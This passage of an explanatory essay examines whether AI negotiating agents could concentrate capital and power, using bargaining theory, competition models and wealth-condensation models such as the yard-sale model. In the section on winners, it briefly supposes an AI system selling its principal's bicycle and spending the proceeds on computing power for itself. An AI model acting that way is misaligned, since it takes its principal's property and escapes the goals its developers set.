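# Could AI-mediated markets concentrate capital and power?

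## The claim and the steps it depends on

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching, bargaining or buying, to pursue a goal set by someone else. Several companies now offer agents that can find a product, fill in a delivery address and pay, and some businesses use agents to negotiate with their suppliers. An AI-mediated market is one in which agents conduct trades for at least one side. Such markets are still small, but some researchers already worry that people and companies with the most capable agents might get better terms than everyone else, reinvest the gains, and after enough rounds hold a large share of all wealth and the influence that comes with it.

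That is a series of claims, some much easier to believe than others. A few terms from economics help separate the claims, and the sale of a used bicycle is enough to introduce those terms.

### One bicycle

Maria is selling a bicycle and Tom wants to buy it. Each has an AI agent negotiate for them, so Maria and Tom are the principals, the people the agents act for. A bike shop has offered Maria $150. This is her outside option, what she gets if she leaves the negotiation and deals with someone else. It also sets her reservation price, the worst price at which she would still trade, since she has no reason to take less from Tom. Tom could buy a similar bicycle from a dealer for $250, so his reservation price is $250. The surplus is the total gain from the trade, the most Tom would pay minus the least Maria would accept, which is $100. Any price between $150 and $250 leaves both of them better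 off, and the exact price determines how they split the $100.

At $200, Tom and Maria split the gain from the trade evenly. But suppose Tom's agent is much better than Maria's. His agent works out roughly how low Maria will go, while hers lets slip that she is moving house on Friday, and they settle at $170. The difference in performance between the agents is the capability gap, and here it moves $30 from Maria to Tom. Tom's edge is his extra gain as a share of the value of the trade, which here is $30 of the $200 the bicycle would otherwise have sold for, or 15%.

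Tom can't get rich on one bicycle, so he tries the same thing on every used bicycle in town. After the first dozen, the sellers who would have accepted a low price have sold, and the rest have noticed that bicycles are selling fast, so Tom has to pay more. Market depth is how much someone can buy or sell before the price moves noticeably, and price impact is how much their own orders move it. The market for a large company's shares is much deeper than a town's market for used bicycles, but large enough orders still move the price.

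The last term describes the whole town and not just Tom. The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and approaches 1 when one person holds everything. For $n$ people with holdings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and average holding $\mu$, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} |x_i - x_j|}{2n^2\mu}$$

$G$ is the average gap between two people's holdings, divided by twice the average holding. If ten bicycle traders have $1,000 each, $G$ is 0. If Tom has $5,500 and the other nine have $500 each, $G$ is 0.45. If Tom has all $10,000, $G$ is 0.9, the highest value possible with ten people.

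### Five steps

With those terms, the argument runs as follows.

1. Agents differ in capability, and the gap lasts long enough to matter.
2. The more capable agent wins better terms. Tom pays $170 where he would have paid $200.
3. The gains accumulate faster than their owners spend them, governments tax them or rivals compete them away. Tom puts his $30 into more bicycles, and it keeps earning. The result is a return gap, a lasting difference between the rates at which two people's wealth grows.
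4. The winners can buy or keep the better agents. Tom's profits pay for a subscription that Maria cannot afford.
5. Wealth becomes influence over others, for example over what laws the town passes about bicycle dealers.

Each step can fail while the others hold. Agents could differ greatly and still agree on nearly the same price. Tom could win every negotiation and spend his gains instead of saving them. Or he could grow rich while Maria uses the same agent, because the best one is free. Chains like this are also less likely to hold than they seem. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier steps hold, the whole chain has about a one in three chance.

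However, there is reason to worry even if not every step holds. The first three steps are enough to widen inequality for a while. The fourth makes an early advantage reinforce itself, and the fifth extends the concern from money to power. All five are matters of degree, so the useful evidence is mostly about size: how many dollars per trade, on how much capital, and for how many months.

### Where the argument comes from

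*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a group at Google DeepMind, describes nearly the same loop. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. The researchers classify these economies by whether someone designed them on purpose and by how permeable they are, meaning how easily events inside them spill over into the human economy. They expect that, without a deliberate change of course, an unplanned and highly permeable sandbox economy will emerge, which in practice means AI agents taking part in the existing economy.

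Tomašev and colleagues describe the feedback loop in their discussion of risks. People and corporations with more money may have agents with more computing power and better data. Those agents would be better at finding regulatory loopholes, monopolising digital resources and knowing things the other side does not. The proceeds would then pay for still better agents. The argument also relies heavily on speed. A skilled human haggler can only do so many deals in a day, but agents could negotiate at a rate closer to that of automated share trading, so a small advantage could recur a very large number of times.

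This argument is verbal and hedged. For the second step, Tomašev and colleagues cite only one early experiment, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), in which more capable models negotiated better deals for their users. They mostly assume the third step, though the size of the whole effect depends on it.

As a remedy, they suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time and access to data. The goal, which they take from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, is that no user would prefer another user's bundle of resources. But they concede that a more capable agent may also bid more cleverly. That looks like a serious problem for the scheme, because starting with equal money doesn't reduce the gap in capability.

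Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Inequality*, first released in October 2025 and revised in August 2026, take the first step apart. They use the title phrase for disparities in power and outcomes that arise from unequal access to agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. So there are three ways for Tom to be ahead of Maria:

- Availability: Tom has an agent and Maria has none, or she has one on paper but cannot afford it, or cannot work out how to use it.
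- Quality: his agent reasons better, works faster, makes fewer mistakes, has access to more tools and databases, or has a more suitable disposition. (An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service.)
- Quantity: he runs fifty agents, which write to every seller in the county at the same time.

The capability of agents and the number of them a buyer runs can vary independently. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which several limited agents outperformed a single stronger one, and other research in which adding more near-identical agents soon brought little further benefit. Giving everybody the same model would therefore not make them equal, because a rich buyer could still run more copies of it.

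They also argue that agents differ from earlier technologies because running many in parallel is closer to directing a workforce than to using a better tool, and because agents compete directly with one another. Two parties with unequal agents may leave the whole negotiation to the software, whereas accountants with unequal spreadsheets still had to settle a price themselves. This direct competition is a little less new than they suggest, since trading algorithms have faced each other on stock exchanges for years, but it would be new for everyday transactions such as bicycle purchases, rents and phone bills.

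Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that AI agents could instead reduce the concentration of capital and power. If capable agents become widely available and the cost of running them keeps falling, a start-up could do work that used to take a large staff, and consumers' agents could compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate. Public agents could fill in the forms that keep poorer people from benefits they are owed. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, make a stronger optimistic case, arguing that agents could give ordinary users the kind of help that mainly the wealthy now get from lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. On that view, Maria gains more than Tom, because Tom could already pay someone to negotiate for him.

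Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School runs large negotiation experiments with AI agents. According to The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, she thinks agents may bring professional negotiating skill to people who could never hire a professional, or may widen the gap between rich and poor if the strongest models go mainly to the well-off. Sharp and colleagues guess that access to basic agents will be broad but that inequality will continue in the most valuable uses.

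The two papers that state the worry are less independent than they look, because Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind is an author of both, and both rely on the same experiment by Zhu and colleagues for the claim that better agents get better deals. Later evidence includes Project Deal, a trial among Anthropic's staff. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* reports that the stronger model in that trial sold the same goods for more.

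### Three counterarguments

The first is competition. If a dozen people nearby are selling similar bicycles and there are many buyers, neither agent can move the price far from $200, so a cleverer agent has little surplus to win. This weakens step 2. It also weakens step 3 somewhat, because rivals copy whatever made Tom money.

The second is market depth. Tom's own buying drives up the price of bicycles, so his profits grow more slowly than his capital, and the compounding in step 3 slows.

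The third is diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first holders to everyone else. If Maria can get an agent as good as Tom's within a few months, the gap in step 1 closes, and in step 4 Tom can't use his money to buy anything better.

None of these bears on step 5, which is about what wealth can buy in politics if it does concentrate, for this reason or any other.

### Who the winners would be

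So far the winner has been Tom, a principal with a better agent. The winner could equally be a retailer, a landlord or an investment fund.

Another candidate is the company that makes the agents or runs the market. A website that takes a cut of every bicycle sale earns about the same whether Tom or Maria bargains better. Meta's agent, Muse, is free to use, and the company is counting on transaction fees from the agent's online checkouts to offset the cost of running it, according to Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Control over access also matters. Amazon has blocked Muse from its retail site, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026), and Pattison and colleagues fear that platforms will shut out outside agents to push users towards their own.

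The distinction matters because the counterarguments do not apply equally to both cases. The diffusion of capable agents shrinks Tom's advantage, but the company collecting a fee on each trade probably does better if everyone in town uses one.

The remaining possibility is that an AI system gains wealth for its own ends, say by selling Maria's bicycle and spending the money on computing power for itself. Tomašev and colleagues expect agents that operate independently of individual people to eventually outnumber personal assistants, but the agents they have in mind would serve agreed social goals. An AI system could accumulate wealth for itself only if its developers had failed to keep it to the goals they intended and it had some way to hold on to property.

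### How much agents trade now

AI agents account for very little of online spending. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026, they placed $20 million of orders through Link, the digital wallet of the payments company Stripe, according to Landymore. Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same weekend a year earlier, which would put the agents' share at about 0.05%. That figure is somewhat too low because Link carries only part of Stripe's agent business, as iProUP's *Récord de compras con agentes de IA en Black Friday* (2026) points out. The same article cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that agents account for 0.4% of e-commerce transactions worldwide and 0.2% of their value.

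Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the company's own network of merchants, reports that agents' orders over those days grew to 197 times the level of the 2025 peak season, though from a tiny base. Forter also puts the average agent order at $218, against $98 for direct purchases. Bain's two percentages imply instead that agents' orders are smaller than average, and nobody seems to have good data on the whole market yet.

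Far more people take shopping advice from AI than let it buy for them. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) cites a Visa survey in which 54% of American adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle the payment. Some of that caution is reasonable. When Visa had 22 agents shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, only 57% of the trips produced a suitable purchase or even a suitable suggestion. KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* reports a finding by Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, that about 8% of shoppers had let an agent buy something for them.

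In most of this shopping, the agent also doesn't bargain. It fills a cart and pays the listed price, so step 2 hardly applies. Negotiation is further along between companies, where agents already work out supplier contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). There are signs of it among consumers too. In The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?*, the columnist hadn't asked for any haggling, but Muse found a cheaper internet plan and offered to phone the provider's retention team to get the bill down.

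## Bargaining theory and the effect of competition on prices

Economists studied step 2, the claim that the more capable agent wins better terms, long before AI agents existed. With their models, we can work out how much a better bargainer gains and how much of that gain competition takes away.

### Two bargainers and one desk

Maria wants to sell a desk. She would accept as little as $40 and Tom would pay up to $100, so the surplus is $60. For now, there are no other buyers or sellers.

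In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two such bargainers would settle where the product of their gains is largest. Economists often add weights to his formula, to allow for one side being the stronger bargainer. Let $s$ be the seller's reservation price, $b$ the buyer's, and $\alpha$ the seller's weight, a number between 0 and 1. The agreed price $p$ is the one that maximises

$$(p-s)^{\alpha}\,(b-p)^{1-\alpha}$$

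Setting the derivative of the logarithm to zero gives $\alpha/(p-s) = (1-\alpha)/(b-p)$, and therefore

$$p = s + \alpha\,(b-s)$$

The seller gets her reservation price plus a share of the surplus equal to her bargaining weight. With equal weights, Maria sells the desk for $70. If a better agent raises her weight from 0.5 to 0.6, she sells it for $76. The extra $6 is a large gain, nearly 9% of the original price.

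But the weight only labels bargaining skill and doesn't explain it. Nash's original formula had no weights, because he assumed that the two sides were equally good at bargaining. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), a survey of the field, this kind of theory was never meant to help people bargain better. Finding out what a more capable agent would do differently requires a model of the haggling itself.

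The standard one comes from Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). Maria names a price. Tom accepts it or, after a delay, names his own, and they can go on like this for ever. Both dislike delay. A gain that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction of the same gain now, $\delta_M$ for Maria and $\delta_T$ for Tom. Suppose Maria keeps a share $x$ of the surplus whenever she makes the offer, and Tom keeps $y$ whenever he does. Maria should leave Tom just enough that he gains nothing by waiting for his own turn, so $1-x = \delta_T\,y$. By the same reasoning, $1-y = \delta_M\,x$. Together these give

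$$x = \frac{1-\delta_T}{1-\delta_M\,\delta_T}$$

Tom accepts the first offer, since he can't do better by refusing it. If both fractions are 0.9, Maria gets about 53% of the surplus and the desk sells for about $71.60. The little extra above $70 is her reward for going first, and it disappears as the delay between offers shrinks. What remains is patience. With very short delays, Maria's share approaches

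$$\frac{r_T}{r_M+r_T}$$

where $r_M$ and $r_T$ are the rates at which Maria and Tom discount the future. This share does the same job as the weight in Nash's formula. For Maria to have a weight of 0.6, Tom must be one and a half times as impatient as she is.

### What a capable agent could be better at

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues point out in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025) that classic bargaining models assume people want to finish because their time is scarce, whereas an AI agent is limited mostly by computing power and so can be more patient. It could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead and talk to many landlords at once.

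One version of Rubinstein's model makes this look decisive. Each round costs each side a fixed sum, and if the side that makes the first offer has the lower cost, it takes the whole surplus. If each round costs Maria a cent for her agent and Tom a dollar's worth of his own time, she sells the desk for $100. She gets the same price if Tom also has an agent and it costs him two cents a round. That is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to take the result literally. With exactly equal costs, the model allows many different prices. Some of the impatience is also the principal's own. If Maria has to be out of her flat by Friday, software can't make her less hurried, although it may hide that she is in a hurry.

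Most people probably think of bargaining skill as hiding information and finding out what the other side is hiding. In a passage quoted in Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist William Stanley Jevons described the art of bargaining as discovering the lowest price the seller would take without revealing the highest price one would pay. Such information can be worth nearly the whole surplus. In the fixed-cost model, if Maria makes the first offer, she gets everything if she knows that Tom's costs of delay are higher than hers, and almost nothing if she knows they are lower. Tom therefore has reason to act as if delay costs him little, and Maria has reason to doubt it. Binmore and colleagues explain that the theory gives no single answer here because many patterns of bluffing and belief are consistent with both sides behaving rationally.

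Capability could also mean the ability to commit. If Maria could make it impossible for herself to accept less than $95, Tom's best reply would be to pay $95. People rarely manage this, because the other side knows they can change their minds. An AI agent might manage it better if its principal could prove to the other side that the agent has a minimum price nobody can change. But Tom's agent could commit in the same way. If Maria's agent cannot go below $95 and Tom's cannot go above $50, there is no sale and they lose a $60 surplus.

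Lastly, an agent could be better at finding somebody else to trade with. This changes the bargaining problem itself, because it brings in competition.

### A second desk

Suppose Tom's agent finds a neighbour with an identical desk who would accept $45. If Tom can buy that desk for $45, he has no reason to pay Maria more. Economists disagree about how this option affects the price Tom and Maria would agree on.

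A common method treats Tom's alternative as the fallback in Nash's formula. Maria and Tom then divide only the $5 between $40 and $45. The price is $42.50 if their weights are equal and $43 if Maria's weight is 0.6, so her better agent earns her an extra 50 cents instead of an extra $6.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, in *An outside option experiment* (1989), consider that method naive. They argue that an outside option should affect the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it. Tom would gain $55 by buying from the neighbour, but only $30 if he could bargain only with Maria, or $24 if she used her better agent. He would therefore leave unless Maria matched the neighbour's price, and she has no reason to go below it. The price is $45 whichever agent she uses, so the better agent earns her nothing extra.

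The two methods differ most when the alternative is poor. The table also covers a neighbour who will not sell for less than $80. Each cell gives the price with equal weights, then with Maria's weight at 0.6.

| Tom's alternative | Treated as a fallback | Treated as a limit on the price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70, then $76 | $70, then $76 |
| The same desk for $80 | $60, then $64 | $70, then $76 |
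| The same desk for $45 | $42.50, then $43 | $45, then $45 |

Which column applies depends on how the talks could end. Osborne's lecture slides, *ECO2030* (2018), distinguish two cases. If chance may end the talks and leave both sides with their fallbacks, a better fallback always improves a bargainer's deal. If a bargainer leaves only by choice, an alternative worse than the deal on offer makes no difference. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986) that Nash's formula can describe haggling driven by impatience or by the fear of a breakdown, so the hard part is choosing the right fallback to put in it. An agent that is talking to a dozen sellers and may close with any of them at any moment looks more like the breakdown case. If so, patience also helps less, because the two sides' weights move towards equality as the risk of breakdown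 comes to matter more than delay.

Experiments with people don't settle the question. In one by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, treating the outside option as a limit predicted the deals well compared with the conventional method. But in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (1993), Kahn and Murnighan varied the cost of delay, the outside options, the chance of termination and who moved first, and the results largely contradicted the game theory. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to shift in the predicted direction, so it seems safest to trust these models about which way a price will move and to doubt the exact figure. For a rival as close as $45, the disagreement hardly matters, since Maria's extra skill is worth 50 cents at most.

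The price also depends on whether a bargainer can make rivals compete. Binmore and colleagues describe several models with one seller and two buyers. Suppose the owner of a painting places no value on it, while one collector values it at $100 and another at $80. If both collectors hear her offers and can respond, the painting sells for about $80. If she has to telephone them one at a time, and can hang up only when it is her turn to make an offer, it sells for about $50, the same as if the second collector did not exist. Agents that can run several negotiations at once should make more markets resemble the first case. That would help whichever side has a choice of partners, even if its agent is no better at bargaining.

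### Many traders

Francis Edgeworth showed in *Mathematical Psychics* that without competition, a contract between two people is indeterminate, because many different terms would be acceptable to both. Perfect competition leaves only one set of terms, and imperfect competition narrows the range without reducing it to one. He complained that indeterminate contracts encourage deception and "objectionable arts of higgling". In *The Rationale of Exchange* (1884), he described the arbitrary part of a private bargain as "becoming extinct in the jostle of competition."

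Economists now express this with the core, the set of outcomes that no group of traders could improve on by trading only among themselves. With Maria and Tom alone, any price from $40 to $100 is in the core. Now suppose four sellers have identical desks and would accept no less than $40, $60, $80 and $100, and four buyers would pay up to the same four amounts. Only prices from $60 to $80 are in the core. If a seller held out for $85, the seller who would accept $80 could offer their own desk for $82. With sixty sellers and sixty buyers spread evenly over the same range, the core runs from about $69.50 to $70.50.

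If skill decides where in that range the price ends up, raising a seller's bargaining weight from 0.5 to 0.6 earns the seller $6 more with one trader on each side, $2 more with four, and about 10 cents more with sixty. The gains from trade are still large, since a buyer who would have paid $100 gets a desk for about $70. But no agent can do much to change that price, because traders can bargain only over the difference between this deal and the next best one.

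Edgeworth's claim that this holds in general went unproved until 1963, when Gérard Debreu and Herbert Scarf gave the first proof, according to the lecture notes *The Edgeworth Conjecture*. They enlarged an economy by adding copies of every consumer, and showed that in the limit only competitive outcomes remain in the core. Aumann's *Markets with a Continuum of Traders* (1964) proves an exact result for a market with a continuum of traders, each too small to affect anything. The core is then identical to the set of outcomes in which everyone trades at prices that balance supply and demand. Aumann said that this does not apply where single traders are large, and gave General Motors as his example.

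These proofs hold even if some traders are cleverer than others, but they assume that any group who could do better together will find one another and make the deal at no cost. That is a strong assumption, and AI agents could bring it closer to being true.

### Where skill keeps its value

The most obvious exception is a good with no close substitute, such as a particular house, a patent or a whole company. If there is only one seller and one serious buyer, bargaining skill can affect the price as much as it could in Maria's first desk sale.

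Private information can also prevent worthwhile trades, and better agents cannot fully remove this problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if buyer and seller each know only their own reservation price, and either might value the good more, then no voluntary procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile trade takes place unless an outsider subsidises it. Suppose each reservation price is equally likely to be anywhere between $40 and $100. The best possible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer values the desk at least $15 more than the seller does, and about 16% of the potential gains are lost. Each side shades its offers to get a better price, so they sometimes fail to agree on a trade that would benefit both. The theorem holds however intelligent the bargainers are. An agent can get around it only by learning the other side's reservation price, and it would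 then probably take most of the gain for its own principal.

Peter Diamond showed in 1971 that the cost of searching can undo competition almost entirely. Suppose a hundred shops all sell the desk for $70, every customer would pay up to $100, and getting a price from another shop costs $1 in time and trouble. A shop can raise its price to $70.90 without losing the customers already there, since they would spend $1 to save 90 cents by going elsewhere. Every shop reasons the same way, so the going price becomes $70.90, then $71.80, and so on up to $100. The number of shops makes no difference. If the cost of searching falls from $1 to one cent, the steps are smaller but the price still rises to $100.

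Diamond's result depends on customers collecting prices one at a time. A shop that knows the customer already has quotes from fifty others can't add its 90 cents. Asking fifty shops at once is a job people would give to an agent, so a mediocre agent might get a buyer a lower price than a brilliant negotiator who visits one shop.

Lock-in works like a search cost that the customer faces on leaving. If Tom already has an arrangement with Maria, and switching to the neighbour's $45 desk would be $20 worth of trouble, he would pay Maria up to $65. The range to bargain over grows from $5 to $25. This is why phone companies have retention teams, and why an agent that threatens to leave, and can carry out the switch, may get a better price.

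Personalised prices let a seller charge each customer close to the most that customer would pay. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make this easier, because people will tell a trusted agent a lot about what they want, and some of that information will reach sellers. They also expect buyers' agents to withhold information to get a lower price. Competition still helps buyers. If Tom can buy the same desk next door for $45, Maria gains little from knowing that he would pay $100. Personalised prices do the most harm when buyers are locked in or the good is unique.

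### Cheaper search, and what sellers may do about it

The title of *The Coasean Singularity?* refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of using markets explains much about how people organise business. People have to find prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that the other side keeps to them. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents will be able to do these jobs for very little. They think the gains will be clearest where companies profit from customers' mistakes, for example by selling people phone contracts that don't suit how much they call. An agent that picks the right contract removes that profit without haggling.

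They do not claim that prices will fall to the competitive level. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops, and it mostly didn't. One possible reason is that people's time became more valuable as they became more productive, so they were still reluctant to spend it comparing prices. Agents would do the comparing for them. Another reason is that products differ. When search is easy, each buyer can find the item that suits them best and may then be less willing to switch to another, so prices can rise. Agents that know their principals' tastes well could strengthen this effect.

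Sellers can also resist pressure to lower prices. Shahidi and colleagues expect some to make prices harder to compare, as some online shops already do to human customers. Sellers' pricing software might also learn to avoid undercutting rivals, which would weaken competition.

AI agents could also cause congestion. When anyone can send a tailored job application with almost no effort, employers get swamped and may find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers could likewise get a thousand enquiries from agents, few of them serious. One remedy is to charge for contact. Shahidi and colleagues describe a service from the internet company Cloudflare that lets website owners charge agents for each page they collect. They think this makes economic sense, since those who cause the traffic would pay for it. But a charge for every price an agent looks up is also a search cost, and Diamond's argument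 depends on search costs. A small fee might do little harm if agents still collect many quotes before buying, which would be worth testing before such fees become normal.

The price of agents also matters. The best human negotiators are expensive because they are scarce, whereas software is cheap to copy. Shahidi and colleagues see this as a reason to expect AI agents to cost less, unless performance depends on how much computing power an agent uses. In that case, people might spend more on an agent when more is at stake. But Shahidi and colleagues doubt that the returns to quality would keep rising indefinitely, so even then a rich buyer might soon find that spending more doesn't help.

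David Rothschild's comment on the paper, *Economists can help ensure the AI disruption brings society to the good place*, puts more emphasis on platforms. He expects consumers to have their own agents that deal directly with businesses' agents, which could make communication between buyers and sellers nearly free. Large platforms could prevent this by restricting which agents can communicate with each other. Customers would then find it hard to leave, and the platforms would keep a disproportionate share of the surplus. Amazon's decision to block Meta's agent looks like an early example, although a shop can have other reasons for blocking software it doesn't control.

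If Rothschild is right, deciding which negotiations can happen may matter more than having the better negotiator. Tom's agent could be the best negotiator available and still pay $100 if Maria's desk is the only one it can see. However, both papers argue mainly from theory, and Shahidi and colleagues call the overall effect on people's welfare an empirical question.

### Groceries, takeovers, wages and procurement

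A better bargainer gains very little when buying groceries. Several shops sell the same products at posted prices and don't negotiate, so there is no opposing agent to beat. An agent can save money by comparing baskets across shops, but a basic agent can do most of that. The main exceptions are personalised discounts and places with only one shop.

Company takeovers are at the other extreme. Suppose a company is worth $10 billion to its present shareholders and $13 billion to the only bidder. Raising the sellers' weight from 0.5 to 0.6 gains them $300 million. A rival bidder who would pay $12.8 billion shrinks the range to $200 million and the value of the extra skill to at most $20 million. An adviser's most useful service may therefore be to find that rival. Private information also matters a great deal, because each side knows things about its own business that the other can only estimate.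 But both sides already pay for very good advice, which probably keeps the capability gap small, and even a large company doesn't make many takeovers.

Wages are in between. Many jobs have a fixed pay scale, so the worker can only take the offer or leave it. In other jobs there is a range of wages both sides would accept, because moving is a nuisance for the worker and finding a replacement is expensive for the employer. If a worker could earn $60,000 elsewhere, and the employer would pay up to $66,000 to keep her, a change of 0.1 in her bargaining weight is worth $600 a year. A large employer negotiates pay thousands of times, while a worker does it a few times in her life. An AI agent could narrow that difference in experience, or widen it if only the employer has a good one.

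Procurement, meaning companies' purchases from their suppliers, varies with the product. Buying standard bolts is like buying groceries. Buying a part made to the company's own design is closer to a takeover, particularly once the supplier has built the tooling and switching would take months.

Agents may struggle to turn a tiny bargaining advantage into a fortune by trading at enormous speed. The goods they can trade thousands of times a day tend to be standardised, with many buyers and sellers, which leaves little room to bargain over price. Deals with a lot of room to bargain tend to be rare and slow. The main exceptions are large companies' pay negotiations and their contracts for specialised supplies, where prices can vary meaningfully and the companies make a great many deals. If better bargaining alone can produce a lasting gap in returns outside financial markets, it will probably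 do so in these negotiations, and the winner is more likely to be a large employer or manufacturer than someone like Tom.

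## Models of how small advantages compound into wealth

A manufacturer that gets slightly better prices from its suppliers has slightly more money at the end of the year. Whether it ends up with a large share of all wealth depends on whether such gains accumulate (step 3). Simple arithmetic rules out some versions of the claim that they do.

### How large a return gap has to be

Suppose one group holds 10% of all wealth and earns 7% a year, everybody else earns 5%, and nobody spends any of it. The group needs about 116 years to own half of everything. If it earns 15% a year, it needs about 24. In general, a group that starts with a share $s$ and earns $r$ a year, while the others earn $q$, owns half after

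$$t=\frac{\ln\frac{1-s}{s}}{\ln\frac{1+r}{1+q}}$$

years. The table shows how long this takes when the others earn 5%.

| Group's yearly return | Years to own half, starting from 10% | Years to own half, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | about 460 | about 970 |
| 7% | 116 | 244 |
| 10% | 47 | 99 |
| 15% | 24 | 51 |

A group that starts with a tenth of the wealth takes only about twice as long to reach the same share of the total, so the gap in returns matters more than the size of the initial fortune. A gap of ten percentage points is enough to get there within one career, but a gap of two would require several generations of heirs to reinvest everything, which heirs tend not to do.

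A better agent gives its principal an edge on each trade, and that edge adds to yearly growth roughly as follows:

$$\text{extra growth}\approx\text{edge}\times\frac{\text{value traded per year}}{\text{wealth}}$$

A household with $100,000 in savings might spend $10,000 a year on negotiable purchases, such as a used car, building work and a phone contract. If sellers' agents get it to overpay by 2%, it loses $200 a year, or 0.2% of its savings. Investing that $200 every year at 5% would give it about $24,000 more after forty years, which is useful but wouldn't move it very far up the wealth distribution. A trading firm with an edge of only 0.1% that turns over all its capital 250 times a year increases that capital by 28% in a year, since $1.001^{250}\approx1.28$.

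The firm's gain also grows with its capital, at least until its own trades move prices enough to erase its advantage. A household that becomes twice as rich doesn't buy twice as many used cars, so its savings on purchases mostly add up instead of compounding. A company that sells to households may do better, because an extra $200 a year from each of a million households is $200 million a year.

All of this assumes that the advantage lasts. If the group with 10% of wealth earns 15% a year while everyone else earns 5%, its share rises to 11.8% after two years, 14.9% after five, and 21.6% after ten. An advantage that starts at this size and halves every year adds up to two years at full strength, so the group's share levels off at 11.8%. If a different group has the best agent each year, most of the gains cancel out. A brief lead in AI could make some people very rich, but it would have to be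 extremely large to transfer half of all wealth.

### The yard-sale model

Wealth can also concentrate when nobody has an edge. The standard example is the yard-sale model, which Anirban Chakraborti proposed in 2002. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, set out the rules. A fixed number of traders share a fixed amount of wealth, and at each step:

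1. Chance picks two traders.
2. They put at stake a fraction of what the poorer one owns.
3. A fair coin decides which of them wins that amount from the other.

Suppose Maria has $100, Tom has $1,000, and the stake in a trade between them is 20% of Maria's wealth, or $20. Maria ends up with either $120 or $80. On average she still has $100, so the trade looks fair.

But if Maria wins once and loses once, she has $100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $96, and she gets the same result if she loses first. What matters over many trades is the logarithm of her wealth, because logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition. For a stake of a fraction $f$ of her wealth, its expected change is

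$$\tfrac12\ln(1+f)+\tfrac12\ln(1-f)=\tfrac12\ln(1-f^2)\approx-\frac{f^2}{2}$$

With $f=0.2$, Maria's expected log wealth falls by about 2% per trade. Tom risks the same $20, but that is 2% of his money, so his expected log wealth falls by about 0.02%. After 100 trades with richer partners, Maria's typical wealth is $13, and she has about one chance in seven of having more than she started with. Her average wealth stays at $100 because of a few very lucky outcomes.

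In some models, one or a few holders end up with nearly all wealth, an outcome called wealth condensation. In the extreme case, one trader gets everything in the long run. Börgers and Greengard credit Christophe Chorro with a short argument for this result. A trader's expected wealth after each trade equals their wealth before it, and their wealth always stays between zero and the total. By a standard theorem of probability, each trader's wealth must then settle toward a fixed amount. But trades keep moving money between any two traders who still have some, so wealth can settle only if one trader ends up with all of it.

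Expected wealth never changes, so each trader's chance of being that winner equals their starting share. Maria, with $100 in a town with $10,000 in total, has a 1% chance. Always staking a smaller fraction doesn't change a trader's chance.

Step 4 of the argument, in which winners buy better agents, amounts to bending the coin in the richer party's favour. Chorro's argument no longer works then, because expected wealth changes with each trade. Börgers and Greengard found a proof that covers this case too. They add up the squares of everyone's shares of total wealth, a measure that competition regulators use for market shares. Suppose the richer party has share $x$, the poorer has $y$, the stake is $w$, and the richer party wins with probability $\tfrac12+\delta$. The sum then rises on average by

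$$2w^2+4\delta w(x-y)$$

The sum can never exceed 1, so the stakes must shrink towards zero, which again leaves one trader with everything. The first term is present even with a fair coin, and the second comes from the better agent's advantage. If Tom beats Maria 55% of the time, one trade between them raises the sum about five and a half times as much as a fair coin would.

### How much redistribution prevents an oligarchy

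Now suppose the town taxes a small percentage of everyone's wealth after each trade and shares the revenue equally. Everyone then has at least their portion of it, so nobody can own everything, however low the rate is. But a tiny group could still own a large part of the wealth. The size of that part depends on whether the tax is stronger than the advantage of being rich.

Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016), in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, let the bias in the coin grow with the difference in wealth between the two traders. Let $\zeta$ measure the strength of that bias and $\tau$ the tax rate on the richest. In a very large population, the share of wealth that ends up with a vanishingly small group is

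$$c_\infty=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \zeta\le\tau\\[2pt] 1-\dfrac{\tau}{\zeta} & \text{if } \zeta>\tau\end{cases}$$

Oligarchs emerge only when the advantage is stronger than the tax. Their share of all wealth then rises smoothly from zero as the advantage grows, reaching half when the advantage is twice the tax. In an earlier version by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer party had a fixed advantage however small the difference in wealth, and the economy jumped straight to one owner.

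Boghosian and colleagues also worked out the speed. The oligarchs' share $c$ follows a logistic equation, the S-shaped curve of a spreading epidemic:

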